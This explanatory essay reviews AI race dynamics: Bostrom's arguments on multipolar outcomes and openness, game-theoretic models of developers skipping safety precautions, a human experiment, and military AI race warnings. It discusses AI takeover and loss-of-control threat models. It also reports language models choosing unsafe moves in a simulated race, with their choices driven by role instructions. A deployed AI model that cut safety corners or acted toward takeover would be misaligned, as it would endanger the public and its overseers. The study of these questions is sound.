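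Bostrom also appealed to self-interest. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for every living person. Most people would rather be sure of one galaxy's resources than have a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a billion galaxies, so they should prefer a guaranteed share to a winner-takes-all contest. The argument is weaker for people who care about their rank relative to others, and it fails for a utilitarian who thinks a billion galaxies could support a billion times as many happy lives.

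Developers have most reason to agree to collaborate early, while nobody knows who will win, because a clear frontrunner gains less from sharing. But a formal joint project at that stage might speed up AI before anyone had solved the control problem. Bostrom therefore preferred to begin with a moral norm that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. A firm could act on this norm by adopting a windfall clause, promising to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year. The promise would cost the firm almost nothing, because it would hardly expect to earn that much.

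### Would one project win?

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with this picture before the book came out. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, recounted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) gives the objection as he had often heard it. It holds that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Trade and theft spread new ideas, and the leader's rivals would be only slightly weaker and could form coalitions against it.

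Kokotajlo argued that a project could still gain a decisive advantage. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later wrote that one of the key arguments had an important flaw and offered an improved version.

Bostrom's historical cases show that leads of months or years are common, but in all six the second country caught up, so they do not answer the objection. His argument depends on the crossover point, after which a lead is supposed to grow instead of shrink. If an AI system still needed discoveries and equipment from the rest of the world at that stage, its rivals could keep up. Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely, but he did not rule out a slow one, and he agreed that several projects would probably go through a slow takeoff together.

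If the objection is right, developers have less to gain from rushing. But the outcome would be multipolar, which Bostrom did not find reassuring.

### Competition after the transition

Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes starts from a scenario associated with Hanson, in which there is little regulation, property is secure, and cheap digital minds, which may be emulations or other AI systems, become available fairly quickly. Since owners can copy digital workers at will, wages fall to the cost of running a machine, far below what a person needs to live. Bostrom compares people to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s as cars and tractors replaced them.

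Unlike horses, people own capital. Owners of capital received about 30 per cent of the world's income and workers 70 per cent, but in this scenario owners would receive nearly all of it. The economy would also grow enormously, so even small savings could become a fortune, and governments could tax the gains to support people without savings.

Population growth could use up that wealth. For most of history, human numbers rose until most people had just enough to survive and raise about two children. Digital minds could quickly return the world to this condition, because a population of software can double in minutes and soon fill the available hardware. The human population would grow more slowly, but over a long period it could also outgrow its income. Bostrom imagined most people then living idly on tiny savings, surrounded by technology they could not afford.

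Competition would also shape the digital minds themselves. An employer might delete a tired emulation every evening and start a rested copy the next morning. Investors would copy the workers who were willing to work for bare upkeep. Whether such workers enjoyed their lives would depend on which mood made them most productive, which Bostrom did not claim to know. Emulations might then buy mental abilities from specialist suppliers, starting with arithmetic and eventually including decisions about their own lives. Any that insisted on thinking for themselves would be less efficient and lose out. Music, humour, friendship and perhaps consciousness could disappear because they were no longer economically useful. In the extreme case, which he called a "Disneyland without children", the economy would be brilliant but nobody would exist to enjoy it.

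Obedient machines would prevent only part of this. If people had completely solved the control problem, anyone could have a machine invest their savings as well as the best machine investor, and the human share of the economy would not shrink for lack of skill. If they had not, the machines' share would approach 100 per cent, although people might still grow richer in absolute terms while their property rights held. But obedience would not protect digital workers. Bostrom presumes that people would have perfected the methods for choosing a machine's motives, so the workers would want to do whatever job they were given, which would make them easy to exploit.

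Bostrom attributes the harm in a multipolar world to a failure of coordination after the transition, rather than to developers who cut safety. This harm would remain even if every system worked as intended, and it could come in addition to an unsolved control problem. Where he links the two, the multipolar world leads to the cuts in safety. If emulations arrived before more advanced AI, rival powers could race to build it and neglect the control problem again.

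Much of this harm falls on the digital minds themselves, who may suffer or lead empty lives, and only part of it is a loss of control. The emulations that hand over their own decisions resemble the banks that cannot bring back their loan officers, but Bostrom worries mainly about whether anything of value survives and says less about who makes the decisions.

### Openness and the leader's margin

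The founding of OpenAI, which promised to share its work, started an argument about how open AI research should be. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, explained that many people feared a few would control the technology and choose its values if research were not open. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), evaluated openness by its effects on the control problem and on the political problem of getting whoever holds advanced AI to use it for the common good. By openness he usually means prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

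His main argument against openness is that it shrinks the leader's margin, which leaves less time for safety work. Developers with the same algorithms and code differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier. If some of the safety work takes six months and has to wait until the AI is otherwise finished, a leader who is two years ahead can stop to do it, but one who is only two months ahead would lose first place. Three of the six contests in *Superintelligence* had margins shorter than six months.

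Having more teams also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree on a pause. Here, unlike in the 2013 model, the least careful team can take the lead from another team.

Some safety precautions would make the AI itself perform worse. Bostrom gives the example of a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a leader well ahead of its rivals could accept this slowdown for a while and use the time to find better methods or arrange a worldwide ban on unsafe systems.

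Bostrom doubted that openness would make up for this by producing many AI systems that keep one another in check. The existence of many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. Systems built from shared code might also share the same flaw.

A tighter race also makes a singleton less likely, so the same policy that weakens safety work can lead to the multipolar world described in the 2014 book. In that world, owners would keep adding digital workers until another one cost as much to run as it could earn by working as hard as possible. If one country protected such workers, production could move elsewhere. Bostrom warned of a world "too fractured and multipolar to be able to influence where it leads". This is the closest he comes to describing a gradual loss of control, since nobody could steer the outcome even if no machine malfunctioned.

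But openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and it lets outsiders check a project's safety work. Bostrom thought outside checks could be especially useful because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, which they can test more directly. Developers who expect to share in a rival's success also have less reason to put speed before safety. He favoured openness about safety methods almost without reservation, and generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance.

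Bostrom called his conclusions "tentative and preliminary", and some of them depend on timing. Code released long before advanced AI will probably have spread anyway by the final stage, so early openness may do little to tighten the race. A developer could publish now and stop later, but if it keeps that option, its openness is no longer a credible promise to share advanced AI, which was one of the main reasons to want openness.

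Whether a close race is desirable also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom gave most weight to existential risk, which threatens all future generations. He thought a close race was more plausibly desirable for people alive now, because it could spread the benefits more widely and most individuals would gain far more from getting some share than from enlarging it.

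## Race models of 2018 and 2019

Bostrom's leader can stop for six months of safety work only while its rivals are far enough behind. A race could last for years, and competitors would see their rivals' shortcuts and could react to them. In a 2019 research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts objected that the 2013 model left out such reactions and did not examine how rewards or penalties might make teams more careful. With Francisco Santos, they then built the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers compete over many rounds and can respond to one another.

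### A race of many rounds

Han and colleagues divide the race into W rounds of development. The first developer to complete them wins a prize B, and developers that finish together share it. Each round's products also bring in a smaller benefit b, which two competitors divide in proportion to their speed.

A safe developer incurs a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds.

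Skipping precautions carries two risks. A developer that always skips them has a probability p_r of suffering a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. One that skips them half the time faces half that probability. In each round, there is also a probability p_fo that others find out, in which case the unsafe developer earns nothing from that round's products but can still win the prize.

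Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. Conditionally safe developers take precautions in the first round, then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

### How a strategy spreads

Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, so their developers copy more successful ones instead of calculating their best move. The population usually has 100 developers, which race in pairs and compare their average payoffs per round. At the strength of imitation that Han and colleagues used most, a developer that earns 10 units less than another adopts the other's strategy with a probability of 73 per cent. Developers occasionally try a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears permanently.

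To predict which strategy will be common, they compared the chance that everyone ends up copying a single safe developer among unsafe ones with the chance that everyone ends up copying a single unsafe developer among safe ones. If the first chance is higher, safe development is risk-dominant. In a large population, a strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more on average than the other against a rival that is equally likely to use either.

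### Two thresholds for a short race

In a short race, B/W is so much larger than b that the prize far outweighs the gains from any single round, and b, c and p_fo drop out of the calculation.

If both competitors are safe, each gets half the prize after W rounds, or B/(2W) per round. If both are unsafe, each gets half the prize after only W/s rounds, which is sB/(2W) per round, and keeps it with probability 1 − p_r. The safe pair is better off when 1 is greater than s(1 − p_r), which means

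p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For safe development to spread, it has to pass the test for risk dominance. A safe developer gets B/(2W) against a safe rival and practically nothing against an unsafe one, which finishes first. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, or sB/W and sB/(2W) per round, each multiplied by 1 − p_r. Adding up both cases, safe development is risk-dominant when B/(2W) is greater than (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), which means

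p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The table gives payoffs per round for one risk level below both thresholds, one between them and one above both. It uses the paper's settings of 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000, a benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1 and a 50% chance of detection.

| Setback probability | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
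|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.2 | 121 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.6 | 60.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 |

At 0.6, a developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet two unsafe developers earn 30.6 each instead of a possible 51 each. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone. Developers in this zone race to the bottom on safety, and a rule that made everyone take precautions would leave them all better off.

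When the risk is above 0.78, in the compliance zone, it is high enough for safe development to spread without a rule. When it is below 0.33, in the innovation zone, developers act unsafely and earn more by doing so, so a rule would only slow them down. Han and colleagues therefore warned against regulating an AI race before finding out which zone it is in.

A conditionally safe developer does no better here than one that is always safe, because it starts retaliating only in the second round, when its unsafe rival already has a lead that the safe developer never closes. Monitoring does not help either, because a developer that gets caught loses only one round's benefit and keeps its chance at the prize. More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five developers, the lower threshold stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer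 that skips precautions and wins.

When p_r is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 in the example, a developer that is sure its rival will be safe earns more by being safe too. In the upper part of the dilemma zone, between 0.67 and 0.78, unsafe development therefore spreads only because developers cannot count on one another to be safe. Giving them reason to expect safety from their rivals might be enough to prevent it.

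The innovation zone depends on how Han and colleagues count payoffs. Unsafe developers win the same prize as safe ones but in fewer rounds, which raises their average payoff per round. If they counted payoffs per race instead, two unsafe developers would expect (1 − p_r)B/2 each and two safe ones B/2 each, so any risk would make the safe pair better off. Skipping precautions is good for the group only if finishing sooner has a benefit, for instance because the developers can then start on the next race. Such a benefit is plausible for a series of ordinary products, but much less so for a technology that people will invent only once.

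The upper threshold depends on the model's assumption that nobody gets the prize after a setback. If a safe rival won it instead, safe development would spread at any risk above 0.54, and much of the dilemma zone would disappear. An ordinary product failure often sends customers to a more careful competitor, but a catastrophe might leave no prize to win.

### Why long races sometimes seem to need more risk

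In a long race, the prize is so distant that developers' earnings come mainly from the benefits of each round. Speed has no effect on whether an all-safe or an all-unsafe population earns more, but the chance of detection, p_fo, has a large effect. Two safe developers earn b/2 − c each. Two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²)b/2 each, since the round's benefit is lost to detection only if both are caught. With a benefit of 4 and a safety cost of 1, the safe pair earns more when p_r is above 0.5 without monitoring, or above 0.33 if the chance of detection is one half.

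Here developers can end up safer than is best for them as a group. Suppose the chance of detection is one half and the setback probability is 0.2. Two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each, and two safe ones earn 1 each. When a safe developer is paired with an unsafe one, the safe one earns 1.8, because it collects the whole benefit whenever its rival is caught, and the unsafe one earns 0.96. A developer therefore earns more by being safe, whichever kind of rival it faces, so all developers become safe and earn less than they would if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues concluded that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for example by monitoring less.

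They found a similar problem with little or no monitoring and an intermediate risk of setbacks, but this result seems to come from an inconsistency in the payoffs. A conditionally safe developer copies an unsafe rival from the second round on, so it should run almost the same risk of a setback, but in the payoff table it runs none. With no monitoring and a setback probability of 0.4, it therefore earns about 2 per round against an unsafe rival, which earns only 1.2. Conditional safety then spreads even though developers would earn more if all were unsafe than if all were safe. If both ran the risk, conditional safety would spread only where it also made the developers better off, and a regulator would have nothing to correct.

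### Sanctions and promises

Han and colleagues meant their model as a baseline for testing incentives. Their agenda had listed several that competitors could apply to one another: refusing to share knowledge with a careless team, damaging its reputation so that it could not recruit, or even attacking its computers. Public institutions could admit only careful teams to a shared pool of research.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises the results of adding sanctions to the game. Punishing every unsafe developer reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it also suppresses useful innovation in the low-risk zone. If sanctions apply only to developers that have voluntarily promised to be safe, unsafe behaviour still falls sharply in the dilemma zone, without over-regulation in the low-risk zone. A regulator would then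 not need to know in advance which zone a race is in, which is the hardest part of the original advice to follow. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same game but varies which developers compete with each other.

In their model, Han and colleagues assume that a race is under way. In the abstract of the 2020 journal version, whose title includes the words "an idealised AI race", they added that people's belief in a race can make it real, whether or not it was real to begin with.

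### Effort and the size of the prize

A model from 2018 treats the race for artificial general intelligence as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor pays for its effort and only the winner gets anything back. Economists built it to study how a government might change the number of teams and the effort they make, which they could not do with the 2013 model.

Two teams choose efforts x and y. With the prize set at 1, the first team's chance of winning is

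ax/(d + x + y),

where a is the best chance its technology could ever give it and d is the difficulty of the research. Each unit of effort costs k. The teams want to win more than they want to make money, so they raise their effort until they only just expect to break even. For the first team this happens when total effort reaches a/k − d.

Suppose that d is 2 and k is 0.1 for both teams, while a is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker. The stronger team avoids a loss as long as the two teams' total effort is no more than 6, and the weaker one as long as it is no more than 4. The stronger team therefore puts in 6 units, the weaker one stays out because it would lose money at any level of effort, and the chance that anyone succeeds is 60 per cent. If the prize doubled, the stronger team's effort would rise to 14.

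The economists inferred that few teams would compete seriously, perhaps half a dozen, which they found somewhat reassuring. But this inference depends on what the strongest team wants. If it aims for profit, it makes less effort, so other teams can compete. In the example, it would put in 1.5 units of effort and the weaker team would enter with 2.5.

Teams try harder for a larger prize, so the main policy they drew from the model is a tax on the winner, set high if its system is "unfriendly" and low if it is friendly. In the example, a team that expected a tax of 50 per cent would cut its effort from 6 to 2, and one that expected to pay more than 75 per cent would give up. They wanted governments to buy AI research, since a buyer can specify safety features and coordinate the suppliers. They also suggested a second prize for less advanced systems, so that the higher cost of competing would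 keep some teams out. This is doubtful even by their own account, because a second prize also makes teams try harder, which makes the dangerous technology more likely.

The larger problem is that the model does not let teams choose how careful to be. It links the prize to effort, and the claim that more effort in a race means less safety comes from earlier literature. The tax also assumes that the government can still collect it. If an AI system took power from people, no government could collect the tax, so the threat of it would deter only developers who expected a milder failure.

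### Who pays for a setback

In their agenda, Han and colleagues wrote that the first general AI systems would probably be extremely powerful and might not be friendly to humans if people failed to develop and control them properly. They planned a model in which every team would lose the race if a disaster occurred. In the model they published, however, an unsafe developer that suffers a setback loses its own winnings. They reasoned that the threat is greater for the creator of an AI system than for others.

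Han and colleagues tested an extension in which a safe competitor also loses part of its payoff when its unsafe rival has a setback. In a short race this changes neither threshold, because a safe developer that has already lost the prize has little payoff left to lose. Even the extension includes no losses for people outside the race, and the measure they call social welfare is the developers' average payoff.

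Counting harm to the public would change the advice considerably. If each setback harmed the public as much as it harmed the developer, the lower threshold at s = 1.5 would fall from 0.33 to 0.17. If it harmed the public nine times as much, the threshold would be about 0.03. Most of the innovation zone would then become part of the dilemma zone, and the case for encouraging risk in long races would also weaken.

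In this model, racing lowers everyone's precautions and also lets a careless developer beat a careful one of equal ability. In the 2013 model, the most capable team still finishes first. Shulman and Armstrong raised a similar worry in 2011, that the most cavalier powers would take the lead.

If every system worked as intended, there would be no setbacks, and the only losers would be the developers who missed the prize. No AI system in the model makes decisions or gains influence, so people cannot lose control to one, either suddenly or gradually. The economists who built the contest model feared that an AI might wipe out humanity, which would be an accident and possibly a takeover. They also feared that a malevolent group might win, or that the winner might keep all the benefits. Both of these harms could occur even if the technology worked perfectly, but they involve control by other people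 rather than by an AI.

### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and Han, reports a test of a version of the game on 471 people, recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. These are the payoffs of the 2019 model with a benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1, a speed of 1.5 and no detection.

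A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but only the winner risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

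Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 55.8 per cent of the time in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group.

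The researchers added the 10 per cent group after people did not behave as the original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in this group, at 64 per cent, and the difference from each of the other groups was barely statistically significant. But they recruited this group months later, from a different mix of countries. About 70 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of those in the 60 per cent group, so the lower risk may not fully explain the difference.

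These results fit the theory poorly. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, rebuilt the evolutionary model that accompanies the experiment. At its main setting, the model predicts unsafe play 99 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent of the time when it is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. The participants showed no such drop. Domingos and Han could match the general pattern only by assuming that people imitate success very weakly and often choose at random.

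They then looked for other explanations, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that participants tended to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. In the fullest regression, after a safe move of their own, their odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). This fits a race to the bottom, but in another regression, with a separate baseline for each pair, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the link may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions from one round to the next.

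The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe moves, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This effect was no longer significant without a control for the player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another.

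Domingos and Han acknowledged that these later analyses were exploratory and do not establish causes. They also pointed out that the competition was the same in every group. Nobody developed the technology alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to having a rival. Players risked only their own earnings, so the results also do not show whether people would take the same risks with the lives of others.

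### Language models in the race

Pham and colleagues first repeated the analysis of human players and got almost the same coefficient for the rival's last move, 0.606. They then had language models play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, came closest to the human figure of 56 per cent.

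Players with similar averages could play very differently. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. The models also differed in how they responded to danger. Gemini 3 Flash was always unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 per cent and about half the time at 90 per cent, whereas GPT-5-nano was unsafe 12 to 15 per cent of the time at every risk level.

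Instructions affected the models' play more than the rules of the game did. Telling a model to play as a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to how they played. If companies let AI agents make such decisions, the agents' instructions could matter more than the size of the risk.

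It is unclear how well the models understood the race, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues also ran races with more than two players, using the two small OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although the 2019 model suggests it would. For GPT-5-nano, it was 16 per cent with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and payoffs changed with the number of players.

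## Warnings of 2018 about military and national AI races

In the race models, a competitor is only a set of payoffs, so it could be a company or a country. Two works from 2018 dealt with actual governments and armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wrote one for American defence officials. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge presented the other at a conference on AI and ethics.

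### What Danzig meant by loss of control

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Danzig's *Technology Roulette* in May 2018. According to its subtitle, the report is about "managing loss of control" while many militaries pursue technological superiority. Danzig was writing about synthetic biology and autonomous systems as well as AI.

By loss of control, Danzig meant that an institution fails to contain its own technology, whether or not that technology is intelligent. He predicted that the American national security establishment would, on a number of occasions, "lose control of what it creates". He also worried about pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses and radiation that other countries might release by accident. A pathogen can kill millions of people without ruling over them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* instead uses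 "loss of control" to mean a takeover by a superintelligent AI built in a race between the United States and China.

Danzig expected three kinds of failure: accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. Emergent effects arise when complex systems interact in ways nobody designed, even if each system does what its makers planned. Sabotage is deliberate misuse, but Danzig could group it with the other two because in all three cases the owner no longer controls the technology.

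He thought simple error was far more likely than a military AI turning on its makers. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), he said that error was as important as malevolence, and that the people who make such errors are often quite smart.

Pentagon officials usually answered such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who makes the final decision to use lethal force. Danzig thought this safeguard had little value and was becoming less valuable. Modern commanders see the battle on screens, through data that computers have collected and combined. If an AI system wrongly attributes a North Korean attack on the power grid to Russia, the commander still makes the final decision but may retaliate against the wrong country.

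The article adds a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet, the battery's crew did not override the automated decision in time, and both airmen died. The US Army then took the batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, which led to the death of a US Navy pilot.

Danzig was concerned about mistakes that nobody catches. He did not treat a commander's dependence on a machine for all information as a harm in itself, although such a commander has given up some real influence, which resembles a gradual loss of control.

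His historical example of failures building on one another is the start of the First World War. Railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation allowed the great powers to deploy huge armies quickly, so each had a reason to strike before its enemies were ready. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without also fighting France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. Even if nothing had broken down, with the railways running on time and the officers following their plans, the leaders would still have had fewer choices than they wanted.

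Some of the danger Danzig described would remain even if every system worked as intended. States could still go to war by accident because their systems or plans interacted badly. People would then lose control of events without any machine gaining power over them.

### Why superiority does not bring security

Danzig accepted that the United States had strong reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but he objected to the assumption that superiority would make the country safe. The main argument for superiority is that it deters attacks. Deterrence works by influencing someone who is deciding whether to attack, so it does not prevent accidents, which are unintended.

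New military technology also spreads. Countries have copied or stolen the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft. Each new owner adds systems that can fail or interact, and Danzig expected many owners to care less about safety than the United States and to spend less on it. An American advance could therefore make Americans less safe, however careful the American engineers were.

The careless states in Danzig's argument have lower standards and smaller budgets to begin with, and would be careless even without a rival, so the argument does not quite describe a race to the bottom on safety. Racing adds to the danger mainly by introducing new technologies sooner and spreading them to more armed forces. The danger also depends on everyone's precautions, not just the winner's.

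Danzig wanted the United States to help its opponents control their technology, because a foreign accident could harm Americans. He proposed agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common plans for emergencies, norms and treaties. At home, he wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as they plan for attacks, and to build ways of limiting failures into a system before they depend on it. He had learned from the insecurity of digital networks how expensive it is to add protection later. He also suggested a built-in off switch, like the one that, after a set time, shut down Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at the Iranian nuclear programme.

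He also reprinted a checklist from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Before starting a programme, IARPA's managers had to estimate how quickly a major rival could turn the technology into a weapon, whether they would regret the work if it leaked, and how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret it. A rival that mistakes a defensive project for an offensive one may start an offensive project of its own, which can lead to a race.

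Danzig cited nuclear arms control as evidence that cooperation can work. In the 1960s many experts expected dozens of nuclear powers, and by 2018 there were nine. But he also said that nuclear weapons had been comparatively easy to contain, because they cannot think, copy themselves or change their own code. By his own account, then, success with nuclear weapons is weak evidence that cooperation would work for AI. He thought that nobody could reliably estimate AI's risks, and he saw no apparent way to stop them from growing.

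### How race talk could start a race

In 2017 Russian President Vladimir Putin said that the country that led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By early 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) asked what harm could come from rhetoric like Putin's and from an actual race. They thought the race was partly real, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

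Their paper shared a best-paper award at the conference in New Orleans where they presented it. Abel (2018), in *AAAI 2018 Notes*, recorded how they divided the dangers there:

| Source of danger | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Race talk alone | It discourages wide debate and consultation, and it can start a real race |
| Race talk together with a race | Developers cut corners on safety, and conflict becomes more likely |
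| Someone winning the race | Power becomes concentrated, with a risk of abuse and conflict |

Talk can start a race by changing what governments expect of one another. Suppose one government announces that the leader in AI will dominate everyone else. Another government, which had mainly wanted AI for its hospitals and factories, now has reason to fear coming second and spends more. The first sees the extra spending as proof that it was right. In the 2013 model's terms, the announcement has raised enmity, because each side now expects to lose more if the other wins.

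Talk of a race can also do harm without speeding up AI development. If winning matters above all else, a long public consultation seems dispensable. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a later paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and describes how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. This is good evidence that people use the race to argue against regulation, but weaker evidence that race talk makes developers go faster, since companies that dislike regulation might have hurried anyway.

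Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to offer governments other ways of thinking about AI. They suggested presenting it as a technology for the global good, as a field where countries can cooperate on safety-critical systems, or as something developers must handle responsibly to earn public trust. They also wanted to spread AI's power and benefits more widely, so that it would matter less who developed it first. In the 2013 model, sharing these more widely would lower enmity directly, while presenting AI differently would lower it only if governments were persuaded.

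They noted that researchers like themselves can hardly explain why safety matters without telling people how powerful AI could become, which may itself encourage a race. Cave was also not confident that good arguments would prevail. In the discussion after the session, he joked that evidence-driven policy "would be a wonderful idea".

Corner-cutting is the only danger on their list that depends on AI systems failing. Even if every system worked as intended, countries could still fight over the lead, and the winner could abuse its power. Corner-cutting might lead to a takeover if the system were powerful enough, but nothing on the list requires a machine with aims of its own. The concentrated power they feared would be held by people, as in the permanent totalitarianism that Shulman and Armstrong mentioned in 2011.

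### Scharre's objection to the term "arms race"

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, agreed that race talk was dangerous but denied that there was an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. By that definition, two or more countries in an arms race increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year normal, and put growth in an arms race above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 25 per cent.

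AI did not come close to causing such growth. By one estimate, the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Doubling that amount in a year would have raised the department's total spending by less than 1 per cent. Private companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons. Scharre compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have military uses but are not weapons.

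Scharre's objection to the term is convincing, but it does little to weaken the worry about safety. A technology race in Dafoe's sense does not require a rapid rise in military budgets, and Scharre accepted that countries might well be in a race to adopt AI. The low cost of military AI does not protect anyone either, because skipping tests saves time whatever the size of the budget.

Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the situation better. In a security dilemma, a state makes itself safer in ways that make other states less safe. They respond, and all of them may end up worse off. Before the gas attacks of the First World War, for example, German fears about French work on poison gas encouraged Germany to develop chemical weapons. Both sides suffered more as a result, and neither gained a great advantage.

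### Untested systems and faster wars

Scharre kept the idea of a race to the bottom on safety. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he argued that the real danger for each country was that a shared belief in a race would lead them all to deploy unsafe systems, rather than that the country would fall behind. The essay's subtitle nevertheless refers to "an AI arms race".

His main historical case is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The case shows that a military organisation in a hurry will skip important tests. It does not show that competition between countries causes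 the hurry, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

Armed forces also have reasons to be careful, since unreliable weapons endanger their own side. But Scharre pointed out that armed forces are used to accidents, which accounted for nearly a third of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020. Bureaucracy doesn't prevent haste either, because a slow programme can still rush one stage. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

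AI posed the added problem that nobody yet knew how to test the systems properly. A 2019 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that the Pentagon's testing methods came nowhere near ensuring safe performance. Danzig had pointed out in 2018 that self-driving cars can practise on public roads, but a military system will meet some enemy tactics for the first time in battle.

Scharre wanted states to spend more on testing and to let their rivals see it. Others have better reason to believe that a government will not rush if it pays for safety research than if it only makes promises. He also advised governments to stop claiming that there was an AI arms race, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a similar recommendation.

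Scharre's other concern was the speed of automated warfare, which would be a problem even if systems were well tested. Machines react faster than people, so a state that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that does not, a problem that Bob Work, then US deputy defence secretary, had raised in 2016. Each side would then automate more to keep up, until fighting moved too fast for people to direct or stop. In financial markets, competing trading programs have caused "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes, but regulators can suspend trading. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre warned that a "flash war" would have no such circuit breaker.

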